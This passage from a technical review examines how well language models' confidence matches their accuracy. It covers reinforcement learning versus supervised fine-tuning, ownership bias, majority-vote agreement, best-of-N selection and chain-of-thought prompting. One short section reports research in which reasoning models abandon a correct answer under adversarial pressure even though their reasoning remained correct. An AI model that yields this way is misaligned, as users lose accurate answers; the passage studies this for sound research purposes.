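The small remaining gap gives an estimate of the models' average confidence. ECE is at least the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, and equals it if the model is overconfident in every bin. In that case, accuracy plus ECE gives mean confidences of 97.4, 97.9 and 97.3 per cent. After correctness-only reinforcement learning the sums were 98.1, 98.8 and 98.6 per cent, so confidence had, if anything, increased. On the moderation set, the smallest model ended with an accuracy of 87.80 per cent and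 an ECE of 12.20 points, the same ECE as an always-certain model with that accuracy.

### Supervised fine-tuning against reinforcement learning

Yaldiz and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, training the models on 500 examples from each task. Supervised fine-tuning used log loss on the correct label. Reinforcement learning used GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward was 1 for a correct label and 0 otherwise. The table gives accuracy in per cent and ECE in percentage points on CommonsenseQA. Its last column shows a modified form of GRPO, described below.

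| Model | Starting model | Supervised | GRPO | GRPO with added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 67.5 / 29.9 | 68.6 / 7.4 | 73.7 / 24.4 | 73.7 / 16.0 |
| 4 billion | 77.0 / 21.0 | 79.1 / 8.8 | 81.8 / 17.0 | 79.2 / 12.9 |
| 8 billion | 80.5 / 16.8 | 81.3 / 6.0 | 83.8 / 14.8 | 82.4 / 10.6 |

Supervised models were much better calibrated than GRPO models but gained less accuracy. They were also better calibrated on two datasets left out of training, the question set OpenBookQA and the moderation set XSTest.

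However, the supervised and GRPO models differ in both their training objective and their output, since the supervised models answer immediately while the GRPO models write a trace first. An immediate answer has no trace to copy from, so the model has to base its probability on the question alone, and log loss rewards it for matching that probability to the outcomes. The lower ECE could therefore come from the training objective, the missing trace or both. Separating these effects would require a supervised model that reasons before it answers, or a GRPO model that does not. The researchers also picked each model's best checkpoint by its results on the test set, so the figures for both methods are probably somewhat too favourable.

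A short calculation shows why a reward for correctness alone gives no reason to be calibrated, even after a trace. Suppose that after a certain trace "Unsafe" is right 70 per cent of the time, and the model gives it probability p. The expected reward is

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p,

which is highest at p = 1. The model would be pushed towards certainty even if it started at a calibrated 0.7. The shortage of moderate traces in the 64 samples is therefore not the whole explanation, because the reward would not favour such traces if they existed. Yaldiz and colleagues make a similar argument but did not test it on a starting model that was well calibrated.

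### A loss on the answer token

Their remedy gives the answer token its own log loss and trains all the other tokens with GRPO as before. The target is probability 1 for the chosen answer if it is correct, and equal probability for every option if it is wrong. The researchers chose equal probabilities because a stronger penalty could push the answer's probability below that of another option, and the final answer would then contradict the trace.

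This lowered ECE relative to plain GRPO for all three models on all four datasets, by up to 8.4 points. Accuracy mostly changed little, though the middle model lost 2.7 points on CommonsenseQA. On OpenBookQA, the modified models had the highest accuracy of all the versions, and two of the three had lower ECE than their supervised counterparts. On the two moderation sets, supervised fine-tuning still had lower ECE in five of six comparisons.

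The choice of target may explain part of that difference. If an answer is correct with probability r and there are K options, the loss is lowest when the model gives the answer a probability of

r + (1 − r)/K.

This is too high by (1 − r)/K, so even a perfectly trained model would be overconfident by its error rate divided by K. With two labels, that is half the error rate, or 5.2 to 5.8 points on the OpenAI moderation set, where the measured ECE was 7.1 to 8.7. With the five options of CommonsenseQA, it is 3.5 to 5.3 points, but the measured ECE was 10.6 to 16.0, so most of the error there has another cause. The added loss had a weight of only 0.001, which may have been too small to move the probabilities all the way.

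Yaldiz and colleagues attribute extraction to how the task is set up, but the same kind of model gave moderate probabilities on the same task after this training rewarded them. Copying with near certainty is therefore a trained behavior that further training can weaken.

The usefulness of the new confidences is harder to judge. Yaldiz and colleagues report ECE and two related measures of calibration error but neither AUROC nor the Brier score, so their tables do not show how well the confidences separate right from wrong answers. Some of the gain in ECE is also available without changing the model. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from confidence to observed accuracy on labelled examples, reduced the largest plain GRPO model's ECE on XSTest from 13.5 to 1.6 points. The largest model trained with the added loss had an ECE of 3.5 points after isotonic regression. For the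 two smaller models, the added loss followed by isotonic regression did better than isotonic regression alone. A later section covers training that rewards a model for the confidence it states.

### When the conversation outweighs the trace

Text other than the trace can also affect the answer. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) examines reasoning models that give up a correct answer under adversarial pressure. When Qwen3-32B first changed its answer, its trace was still correct in 50.7 per cent of cases on one multiple-choice set, 50.0 per cent on another and 55.1 per cent on short-answer questions. The share was 32 per cent on GSM8K, where the answer is the last number in a chain of arithmetic, but only 25 answers changed on that set.

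The gap between what the trace concluded and the final answer was large in models that reason in a separate channel, and small in a model that reasons within its reply and in Qwen3 with reasoning switched off. The swap results may therefore hold only when nothing else in the conversation favours a different answer.

Seeing its earlier answer can also make a model less likely to change it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, had Gemma 3 12B choose between two latitudes for a city. They then gave it advice, supposedly from another model, and asked for a final choice. In some runs the first answer stayed visible, and in others "xx" replaced it. The model changed its answer in 32.5 per cent of runs when the first answer was hidden and in 13.1 per cent when it was visible. When the first answer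 was visible and the advice was blanked out, the model never changed its answer.

The prompts were otherwise nearly identical, so this is good evidence that showing the model an answer makes it stick to that answer. But Kumaran and colleagues compared showing the answer with hiding it, so we cannot tell from this result alone whether it matters that the answer was the model's own.

### Presenting the model's answer as the user's

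Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested authorship more directly. They used six open-weight models (one small and one large from each of the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families), mostly on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

The researchers first measured how much of the miscalibration of chat models comes from instruction tuning and how much from the chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into user and assistant turns. The models answered without a reasoning trace, and the researchers took the probability of each option as its confidence. Base models had an average ECE of 6.2 points. Instruction-tuned models averaged 19.3 without the template and 22.0 with it. Average accuracy rose by 3.7 points with tuning and by another 1.1 with the template. The effect of tuning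 ranged from 2 points of ECE in the largest Llama model to 32 in the smallest Gemma model.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed an answer either in the assistant's turn, as the model's own reply, or in the user's message. They measured confidence in three ways: the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether the answer was correct, a stated percentage, and a choice from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high". Average confidence was higher for the assistant's answer by 15.8, 18.1 and 26.8 points respectively, and expected calibration error was higher by 9.8, 17.9 and 26.1 points. The researchers call this "ownership bias". The direction was the same in GPT-5.2, a proprietary model, with confidence gaps of 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points.

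One recommendation is to move a model's answer into the user's message before asking how confident the model is, which needs no retraining. This lowered confidence, whereas it should have raised it if the models were mainly trying to agree with the user.

The design leaves some doubt about what causes the gap. On MMLU, the researchers placed each of the four options, one at a time, in the assistant's turn, so the model would not have chosen most of these "own" answers. The wording changed with the speaker, since one prompt uses "your answer" and the other "the answer". This difference may account for part of the gap, and using identical wording would isolate the effect of the speaker. The prompts also contain no reasoning trace, so the results do not show whether a model would judge its own long argument more critically if a user appeared to have written it.

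The starting point for this improvement was also very poor. Because exactly one of the four options is right, always giving each option 25 per cent confidence yields an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.188. With the answer in the user's message, the average Brier scores were 0.208 for the "true" probability, 0.352 for the percentage and 0.181 for the phrases. Only the phrases beat the constant 25 per cent, and only slightly. The average confidences over the four options still added up to between 135 and 243 per cent, compared with 198 to 315 per cent for the assistant's answers. Changing the speaker therefore removes some overconfidence but does not by itself make the confidence informative.

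### Suppressing phrases linked to confidence

In *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) examined how the wording of a reasoning trace relates to the model's confidence in its answer. They ran six reasoning models and three instruction-tuned models on 21,500 multiple-choice questions from five datasets. After each trace they added "So, the answer is" and took the probability of the chosen option as the confidence. They then fitted a regression to predict this confidence from how often each short phrase occurs in the trace.

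In a version of DeepSeek-R1 built on Llama, "wait", "hmm" and "looking options" (the analysis drops small words) were associated with higher confidence, and "perhaps" with lower confidence. Developers sometimes insert "wait" to make a model reason for longer. The same phrase often had a positive weight in one model and a negative one in another, so no single list of overconfident phrases applies to all models.

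To test for a causal effect, Ozaki and colleagues told each model to answer again without the five phrases most strongly linked to high confidence. ECE fell in seven of the nine models, stayed the same in one and rose in the other. They take this as evidence that the phrases cause overconfidence and that suppressing them calibrates a model without hurting its accuracy.

Their results support this only weakly. In the Llama-based R1 model, ECE fell from 24.5 to 7.9 points, but accuracy also fell, from 62 to 25 per cent, about the level of guessing. In the R1 model built on Qwen3, accuracy rose from 75.9 to 82.6 per cent while ECE fell by only 3.2 points, so average confidence probably went up. The clearest success was Phi-4 mini, whose accuracy hardly changed while ECE fell from 28.5 to 12.8 points and AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.71.

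The reverse test supports the same conclusion. If the phrases cause overconfidence, instructing a model to use them should worsen its calibration, but ECE fell in five of the nine models. Either instruction leads the model to write a new trace, which can differ in length, method and conclusion as well as in the five phrases. The instructions also changed the prompt outside the trace, whereas the trace swap changed only the reasoning text.

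The wording of the instruction also mattered. The original prompt stated that the phrases lead to overconfidence, and the researchers repeated the test on the six reasoning models without that remark. In Nemotron, an 8-billion-parameter model from Nvidia, the original prompt had reduced ECE from 41.5 to 33.4 points, but the new version reduced it only to 40.4. Most of the improvement in that model seems to have come from mentioning overconfidence, not from leaving out the phrases.

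## Experiments that sample many traces and count agreement

Researchers can show that an answer follows its trace by editing the trace. They can also measure how much the answer depends on the particular trace by sampling many traces from the same prompt and counting how many reach each answer. How useful the resulting agreement rate is as a confidence estimate depends on how precisely a small sample measures it and how often the most common answer is correct.

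### A vote that became a confidence score

Researchers first counted sampled answers to make models more accurate. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 chains of thought and returned the most common answer, instead of following the usual practice of taking one chain at temperature 0. They reasoned that a hard problem has several ways to reach its one correct answer, whereas mistaken chains are less likely to agree. On GSM8K, the vote raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent.

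As a side observation, Wang and colleagues found that accuracy on the same problems rose with the percentage of samples that agreed with the most common answer. They suggested using low agreement as a sign that the model is unsure.

The procedure has changed little since:

1. Fix the prompt and temperature, and sample k traces independently, each with its final answer.
2. Extract the answers. Wang and colleagues prompted their models to finish with "The answer is" and took the first number after that phrase, or the whole string for non-numerical questions.
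3. Normalise them, so that "18", "$18" and "18.00" count as one answer.
4. Count how many samples gave each answer.
5. Return the most common answer and divide its count by k to get the agreement rate.

An experiment needs a rule for whether to count samples without a readable answer. If six of ten samples end at 42 and two have no readable answer, the agreement rate is 0.6 with those two in the total and 0.75 without them.

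### How precise the share is

If the model ends at an answer with probability p, the share of k independent samples that reach it has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/k).

The sampling error in an agreement share shrinks with the square root of the number of traces, so halving it takes four times as many traces. If six of ten traces agree on an answer, the model's true probability of giving that answer could be between about 0.3 and 0.9.

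The winning answer's share is also biased upward, because the same samples are used to pick the winner and to estimate its probability. If a model reaches each of two answers with probability 0.5, one will usually lead by chance in ten samples, and the leader's share will average 0.62. The table gives the standard error and this bias for two common sample sizes.

| | k = 10 | k = 40 |
|---|---|---|
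| Standard error if p = 0.6 | 0.155 | 0.077 |
| Standard error if p = 0.9 | 0.095 | 0.047 |
| Mean winning share, two equally likely answers (true value 0.50) | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Mean winning share, four equally likely answers (true value 0.25) | 0.42 | 0.33 |

A model that guesses at random on four-option questions is right 25 per cent of the time, but its most common answer across ten samples appears in 42 per cent of them on average. Sampling noise alone therefore makes the model look overconfident by 17 percentage points.

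A leave-one-out estimate removes the bias for a single attempt. It scores each sample by the share of the other samples that reached the same answer, which is (n − 1)/(k − 1) if n of the k samples gave that answer. In the ten-trace example, with six traces at 42, three at 36 and one at 40, the estimates are 5/9, 2/9 and 0 instead of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Each is unbiased because the other nine attempts play no part in choosing the answer they are used to assess. With two samples, the estimate is 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't. A later section describes how a model can learn its agreement rate from such single comparisons.

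The leave-one-out estimate only partly corrects the upward bias in the plurality answer's share, because all the samples helped choose that answer. With two equally likely answers and ten samples, the estimate still averages 0.58 rather than 0.5. Using half the samples to pick the answer and the other half to measure its share removes this bias but increases the standard error.

Someone with enough labelled questions can skip these corrections and fit a curve from observed agreement to accuracy. The curve accounts for the bias, but only at the k used to fit it, because 6 out of 10 and 24 out of 40 have different biases even though both are 60% agreement.

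### Temperature and cost

The sampling temperature affects agreement more directly than it affects the vote. Suppose a single token decides which answer a trace reaches, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Sampling at temperature 0.5 squares and rescales these probabilities, as marginal sharpening does with K = 2, and the top one rises to 0.78. Agreement increases by 18 points, but the vote is no more accurate. In real traces the temperature acts on every token, so the effect is harder to predict. Wang and colleagues found that the accuracy of the vote was robust to their sampling settings, but this does not imply that the agreement rate is also robust.

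Wang and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the model. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Mirror-Consistency*, sampled 20 answers at 0.4. The ECE of the agreement rate for GPT-3.5-turbo was 8.1 points on GSM8K and 4.4 on SVAMP, another set of arithmetic word problems. For Qwen-turbo it was 15.4 and 19.6 points, and the agreement rate overstated accuracy. The Qwen vote was wrong on 20.9 per cent of SVAMP questions, so an ECE of 19.6 means that the samples almost always agreed, whether they were right or wrong. The answer-token probability after a single trace behaves similarly.

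This method requires generating k full traces per question. The samples are independent, so a provider can run them in parallel and the user waits only for the slowest one. Wang and colleagues recommended starting with 5 or 10 samples because the accuracy of the vote levelled off quickly. A confidence estimate needs more samples than the vote does, since ten may be enough to identify the most common answer but still leave its share uncertain by 15 points.

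Stopping early saves samples when the answers agree. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) simulated a rule that stops at consensus on stored sets of 50 samples. The rule used 19.8 samples on average without increasing the vote's errors. However, the agreement rate at the stopping point is no longer a fair estimate. A rule that stops after three identical answers would report full agreement on a quarter of the questions where the model is evenly split between two answers.

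### Other ways to summarise the same samples

The plain vote share ignores how the remaining samples are spread. If six of ten samples answer 42, the other four may split into three for 36 and one for 40, or they may give four different numbers. Two common alternatives account for the spread, but they rank these two cases in opposite orders.

The first-second distance is the winning answer's share of the samples minus the runner-up's. Suppose six of ten samples agree. The distance is 0.3 if the runner-up has three votes and 0.5 if the other four answers all differ, so it indicates higher confidence in the scattered case. Entropy over answers, −Σ p log₂ p, is 0 if all samples agree and rises as they spread. It is 1.30 bits with the strong runner-up and 1.77 bits with the scatter, so it indicates lower confidence in the scattered case. If wrong answers mostly come from random slips, the distance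 ranks the two cases better, because scattered errors are unlikely to outvote the most common answer.

Neither the plain share nor the distance is a probability of being correct. The distance is lower than the share whenever a second answer appears, so using it helps calibration only if the share was too high. In Huang and colleagues' tests, switching from the share to the distance reduced ECE for the overconfident Qwen-turbo from 15.4 to 12.7 points on GSM8K, but raised it for GPT-3.5-turbo from 8.1 to 17.0.

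Huang and colleagues also changed how the samples are generated. When a new answer differed from the current majority, their method had the model compare the two and add a checklist of what to verify to the prompt for the next attempt. With 19 model calls against 20 for ordinary voting, ECE fell in all four tests, to 10.2 points for Qwen-turbo on GSM8K. The attempts must run one after another, and because each depends on earlier ones, their agreement no longer estimates the marginal probability under the original prompt. The standard error above does not apply either.

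**Averaging probabilities.** Anyone with access to token probabilities can replace each vote with the probability p(a|x,z) that the model gives an answer after the trace, and average these over the traces. The expected value is the same marginal as before, but the variance is never higher. If a model gives answer A a probability of 0.8 after half of its traces and 0.4 after the other half, averaging ten traces is as precise as counting 60 votes. When every trace ends near certainty, as the traces in the swap experiments did, the advantage almost vanishes. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 it saves about 4 per cent of the samples. (The next section compares agreement with the answer-token probability in vision-language models.)

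The marginal sharpening method of Arzhantsev and colleagues multiplies the probabilities that K traces give an answer instead of averaging them, so the expected product is the K-th power of the marginal. A single trace that gives the answer almost no probability makes the product tiny. The method samples the traces first, then writes one shared answer token by token, favouring tokens that many of the traces support. It needs no rule for deciding when two answers are the same, which matters most for programs. With 32 traces per question and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it solved 34 to 35 per cent of the programming-contest problems in LiveCodeBench, compared with 31 per cent for a vote and 30 per cent for a single sample. On 500 competition mathematics problems, where answers are easy to match, the vote did slightly better, with 93.2 per cent against 92.4 to 92.8.

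**Weighting votes by confidence.** Wang and colleagues had already tried weighting each vote by the probability of its trace and answer. Using raw probabilities lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 74.4 per cent with unweighted votes to 59.9 per cent. Normalising the probabilities for length made the weights nearly equal, so accuracy was almost unchanged at 74.1 per cent. Wang and colleagues concluded that the model was poor at distinguishing correct solutions from wrong ones.

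Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, got more information from such scores by exaggerating the differences between them. Their method, Confidence-Informed Self-Consistency, gives each trace a score c, weights the trace in proportion to exp(c/T) and adds up the weights for each answer. T is a tuning parameter, separate from the sampling temperature. A very large T gives the ordinary vote, and a T near 0 selects the answer of the single most confident trace.

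The best score was the probability the model gave to "1" when a short prompt after the finished trace asked it to rate its answer 0 or 1. This adds about 20 tokens per trace. Across nine models and four datasets, ten samples weighted by this score were as accurate as 18.6 samples in an ordinary vote, which is 46 per cent fewer samples. With five weighted samples, the reduction was 41 per cent.

The best-calibrated scores helped the vote least. Written ratings of 0 or 1 had an ECE of 0.5 points after rescaling, but reduced the number of samples by only 10 per cent. Taubenfeld and colleagues explain this with a simple case. Suppose a model gets easy questions right 95 per cent of the time and hard ones 5 per cent of the time, and its confidence is always 0.95 on the easy ones and 0.05 on the hard ones. These confidences are perfectly calibrated, yet they cannot help choose between two answers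 to the same question. To test how well the scores could do this, the researchers compared pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same question. The right answer had the higher score in 52.2 per cent of pairs with the written ratings, hardly better than chance, and in 62.3 per cent with the probability of "1".

A weighted share works well for choosing an answer but is a poor measure of confidence in it. In the ten-trace example, suppose the three traces ending at 36 each score 0.9 and the other seven each score 0.5. With T = 1, the weighted share of 42 is 0.52, but with T = 0.2 it falls to 0.21 and 36 wins with 0.76. Taubenfeld and colleagues chose T to make the vote more accurate, so nothing in the method makes the share match how often the answer is right.

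### An early calibration test with programs

By 2023 researchers were using agreement among sampled answers directly as a confidence score. In *Program-Aided Reasoners (Better) Know What They Know*, Kabra, Rangreji and colleagues (2023) compared ordinary chain of thought with prompting the model to write a Python program and then running it to get the answer. They drew ten samples per question at temperature 1 from two OpenAI models and two LLaMA 2 models, on five sets of reasoning problems.

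The agreement rate had a lower ECE with programs in 15 of the 20 comparisons: all ten for the OpenAI models but only five of ten for the LLaMA models. Programs were also more accurate, which can lower ECE by itself. After a statistical adjustment for accuracy, the advantage remained for the OpenAI models but not for LLaMA. The adjustment rests on few data points, since there were only five datasets and one had only 32 questions.

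Kabra and colleagues observed that the prompt with more similar samples and lower answer entropy was usually better calibrated, but one of their own results is a reason not to rely on this. When OpenAI's text-davinci-003 counted objects with ordinary chain of thought, its answers mostly agreed, with an entropy of only 0.36 bits, but its accuracy was 59 per cent and its ECE 29 points.

For the largest LLaMA model, sampling below temperature 1 improved calibration with both kinds of prompt. Lower temperatures raise agreement, so the model's agreement at temperature 1 was probably too low. This fits Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that base models were underconfident about the plurality answer.

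### The 2026 audit

Ding's audit is the largest test of agreement as a confidence score. In it, 53 participants in a graduate computer science course drew 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1, with 50 samples per question at temperature 1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are integers from 0 to 999.

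Each participant ran one of three comparisons on both benchmarks: nano against mini, mini with and without a chain-of-thought prompt, or mini against the full GPT-4.1. This gives six conditions on each benchmark, and the table shows those for GPQA. The last column gives the share of wrong votes among the results with at least 80 per cent agreement.

| Condition on GPQA | Mean agreement | Accuracy of the vote | Rank correlation | Results with at least 80% agreement | Vote wrong among these |
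|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 50% | 50% |
| Mini (against nano) | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 67% | 43% |
| Mini, no chain-of-thought prompt | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 59% | 39% |
| Mini, chain-of-thought prompt | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 59% | 28% |
| Mini (against GPT-4.1) | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 77% | 48% |

The rank correlation measures how strongly a higher agreement rate is associated with a correct vote. It was positive in all twelve combinations and ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, with the higher values on AIME. Ding calls this a weak signal.

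That is fair for GPQA but somewhat harsh for AIME. A rank correlation with a yes-or-no outcome can reach at most about 0.87 when half the votes are right, and less when the split is uneven. The best AIME correlation, 0.59, corresponds to an AUROC of at most 0.87, which is a useful ranking. GPT-4.1's correlation on GPQA corresponds to an AUROC of at most 0.62, which is only slightly better than chance. When a model cannot solve an AIME problem, its answers can spread over a thousand numbers, so agreement drops. GPQA has only four options, and even random guesses would give an average agreement of about 0.32 over 50 samples.

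On GPQA, agreement was a poor estimate of the probability that an answer was correct, and it also ranked answers poorly. GPT-4.1's ECE was 41 points, equal to the gap between its mean agreement of 0.89 and the vote's accuracy of 0.48, so agreement was too high across the whole range. GPT-4.1's samples agreed more than mini's, but its accuracy was no higher. Ding repeated this comparison with fixed model versions on 48 questions, with 20 samples each. Agreement was again 0.89 for GPT-4.1 and 0.82 for mini, this time with equal accuracy, though the differences in ECE and correlation were too small to be significant in a test of that size. Post-training may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but Ding did not test this explanation.

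The row for the chain-of-thought prompt is the most relevant to models that reason. This prompt raised accuracy and had the lowest share of wrong votes at high agreement, 28 per cent, but it did not clearly improve the correlation between agreement and correctness. The two figures near 50 per cent come from prompts that did not ask for reasoning. The main study includes no reasoning-trained model.

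Ding tested three Claude models, which reason internally, on 48 GPQA questions, drawing ten samples per question without control over the temperature. Claude Opus 4.7 had a mean agreement of 0.94, and its most common answer was right 58 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. When at least 80 per cent of samples agreed, the most common answer was wrong in 36 per cent of cases for Opus and 20 per cent for Sonnet. Some of these errors may come from the answer key, since Ding found GPQA questions that looked ambiguous or mislabelled, including one keyed B that four models all answered D.

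On 50 GPQA questions, Ding also compared GPT-4.1 mini's agreement rate with its stated confidence and with the probability it gave "true" when asked whether its answer was correct. The rank correlations were 0.31, 0.21 and 0.19, but the margins of error were too wide to be certain of their order. Combining the ranks of the signals reduced ECE from 30 points for agreement alone to 13, which suggests that the signals carry partly different information.

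### Errors that the samples share

When most traces share a mistake, sampling more of them makes a majority vote more likely to choose it. If a model reaches a particular wrong answer 60 per cent of the time and the right one 40 per cent of the time, a vote among 11 attempts is wrong about 75 per cent of the time, and a vote among 41 is wrong about 90 per cent of the time.

In Ding's study, several participants often ran the same question with their own prompts, which gives some idea of how common such errors are. A model counted as confidently wrong on a question if at least 80 per cent of its samples agreed and at most 30 per cent were correct. GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who ran the question on 28 per cent of GPQA questions, and for at least one participant on half of them. On average only two or three participants ran each question, so "every participant" is a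 weaker condition than it sounds.

One cause may be a preference for certain letters. GPT-4.1 mini chose D about 16 per cent of the time, with the options in their original order or shuffled, although D should be right a quarter of the time. Shuffling also reduced the accuracy of its vote from 50 to 29 per cent. A preference for letters does not easily explain this drop, because the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters before shuffling. The model may have memorised the questions with their options in the original order, or the result may partly be noise, since the test had only 48 questions.

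Agreement from a different company's model is weaker evidence than agreement from an independent source would be, because the two models may tend to make the same mistakes. On 46 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14, and on 10 of these (71 per cent) they chose the same wrong option. Given how often each model picks each wrong letter, about 38 per cent would have matched if their errors were unrelated. The result for Claude Haiku 4.5 was similar, and the one for Opus 4.7 pointed the same way but was not statistically significant. Similar training data, common misconceptions or errors in the answer key could all produce such matches.

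### Choosing the most confident trace

Instead of counting votes, a system can sample N answers, have a model score each one and return the answer with the highest score. This is the limit of confidence-weighted voting as T approaches 0. Even if the score is perfectly calibrated for individual attempts, the selected answer may be less likely to be correct than its score implies, because it was chosen for having the highest score.

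Suppose half the questions are easy, and 90 per cent of attempts at them are right. The other half are hard, and 10 per cent of attempts at them are right. A scoring model marks 80 per cent of right attempts and 20 per cent of wrong attempts as "high". Among all attempts marked "high", 80 per cent are right, so 0.8 is a calibrated confidence for them.

Most attempts marked "high" come from easy questions, where 74 per cent of attempts get that mark, against 26 per cent on hard ones. If the system draws 32 attempts per question and returns one marked "high", hard questions supply half of the returned answers, because nearly every question has at least one such attempt. A "high" attempt is right 97 per cent of the time on an easy question but only 31 per cent on a hard one. The returned answers are therefore right 64 per cent of the time on average, while the reported confidence is still 0.8.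 With four attempts per question, accuracy is already down to 70 per cent.

Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *StartLux-Decision*, measured how selecting the highest-scoring response affects calibration, using models trained to assign probabilities to listed options. When their 9-billion-parameter model scored individual responses, 92 per cent of those given a confidence between 80 and 90 per cent were correct. When the system returned the highest-scoring of 32 candidates, 78 per cent of the returned responses in the same confidence range were correct. Selection made the slightly underconfident model overconfident without changing its weights.

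Zhuang and colleagues calibrated the scores on individual responses for 113 pairings of a model that writes responses with a model that scores them. With 16 candidates, the selected responses were still overconfident in 111 pairings, and the gap grew with the number of candidates in every run. Noise in the scores adds to the problem, because the top score is more likely than others to be one that chance has pushed up. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse, and it also biases the winning share in a vote upwards.

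Zhuang and colleagues set confidence thresholds on individual responses so that at most 5 per cent of accepted answers would be wrong. When each answer was selected from 16 candidates, the error rate exceeded that target in 44 of 67 pairings. When they set the thresholds on selected responses instead, the error rate never exceeded 5 per cent.

Their remedy is to calibrate on the output of the whole procedure. They run the selection on labelled questions and fit the probability of a correct result as a function of the winner's score, the mean score of all candidates and the number of candidates. The mean helps because it indicates how hard the question is. In the invented example, about 24 of 32 attempts at an easy question get the "high" mark but only about 8 at a hard one, so the system can use the losing candidates' scores to decide whether to report 0.97 or 0.31. Across 184 settings, including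 systems that pass uncertain questions to longer reasoning or a larger model, the gap between confidence and accuracy was as large as 20.5 points before this calibration and at most 2.7 points after it. On datasets not used in the fitting, up to 6.1 points of overconfidence remained.

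## Comparisons of the same model with and without chain-of-thought prompting

The sampling studies mostly kept the prompt fixed and drew more answers. In other studies, researchers vary the prompt by asking one instruction-tuned model the same questions twice, once for the answer alone and once for step-by-step reasoning followed by the answer, and compare accuracy and calibration.

### What the comparison isolates

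The model's weights are the same with and without chain-of-thought prompting, so differences in knowledge or training cannot explain a difference in calibration between the two runs. For example, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* that instruction tuning worsens calibration, but that harm is present in both runs.

Accuracy usually changes with the prompt. If a model is overconfident, higher accuracy lowers its ECE even when its confidences stay the same, so a fair comparison needs some control for accuracy.

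Measuring how chain-of-thought prompting affects calibration requires prompts that differ only in the reasoning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, concluded that chain-of-thought prompting leads to miscalibration, partly from tests of Meta's LLaMA models on four reasoning datasets. The 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 35.6 per cent with no examples to 64.4 per cent with four worked examples that included explanations, and the expected calibration error (ECE) of its answer-token probability rose from 4.8 to 28.3 points. But examples can raise ECE even without reasoning. When the same model classified film reviews as positive or negative, a single example raised ECE from 8.3 to 16.3 points. The CommonsenseQA comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the examples from the effect of the reasoning.

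One of their cases, an example of a confident error, asks what a curious person who is blind and paralysed would do. The correct option is "analyse", but the models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters each reasoned to a wrong option and gave it probabilities of 0.50, 0.87 and 0.97 respectively.

### Multiple-choice questions in text

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, ran a closer comparison using five open models with 7 to 11 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. They tested the models on all 57 subjects of MMLU, more than 15,000 questions. They used one prompt to get only the letter of the answer and another to get at least three steps of reasoning first. Both prompts contained the same worked example, but only the second included its reasoning.

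In all seven models, both accuracy and the average probability of the chosen option were higher with chain-of-thought reasoning. The probability rose more on wrong answers than on right ones, which may be partly because right answers started with higher probabilities and had less room to rise. Even so, the averages for right and wrong answers moved closer together, which makes the probability less useful for telling them apart.

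Fu and colleagues also controlled for accuracy by comparing ECE on only the questions where the model chose the same option with both prompts. Accuracy on those questions is the same for both prompts, so any difference in ECE comes from the confidences. The table gives ECE in percentage points.

| Model | All questions, direct | All questions, reasoning | Same option, direct | Same option, reasoning |
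|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 28 | 6 | 21 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 11 | 29 | 6 | 21 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 38 | 22 | 29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 23 | 24 | 17 | 19 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 22 | 30 | 14 | 23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 21 | 18 | 12 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 13 | 11 | 7 | 9 |

Across all questions, reasoning raised ECE in five models and lowered it in the two from OpenAI. On the questions with unchanged answers, it raised ECE in all seven. The effect of accuracy is clear in GPT-4o mini, whose ECE fell by three points overall but rose by two on the questions with unchanged answers, where accuracy could not improve.

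Calibration worsened by about 15 points for the Llama models and only 2 for the OpenAI models, so the evidence that reasoning degrades calibration is much stronger for small open models. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that most of their models were small and that they used a single benchmark. GPT-4o's Brier score improved from 0.28 to 0.22 when they counted all questions. (Some of their scores are as high as 0.80, so they presumably add up the squared errors over all four options, which makes the scores not comparable with Brier scores for a single answer.) Someone using GPT-4o for such questions gets better answers and a slightly better Brier score from the reasoning prompt, but should trust a given probability less.

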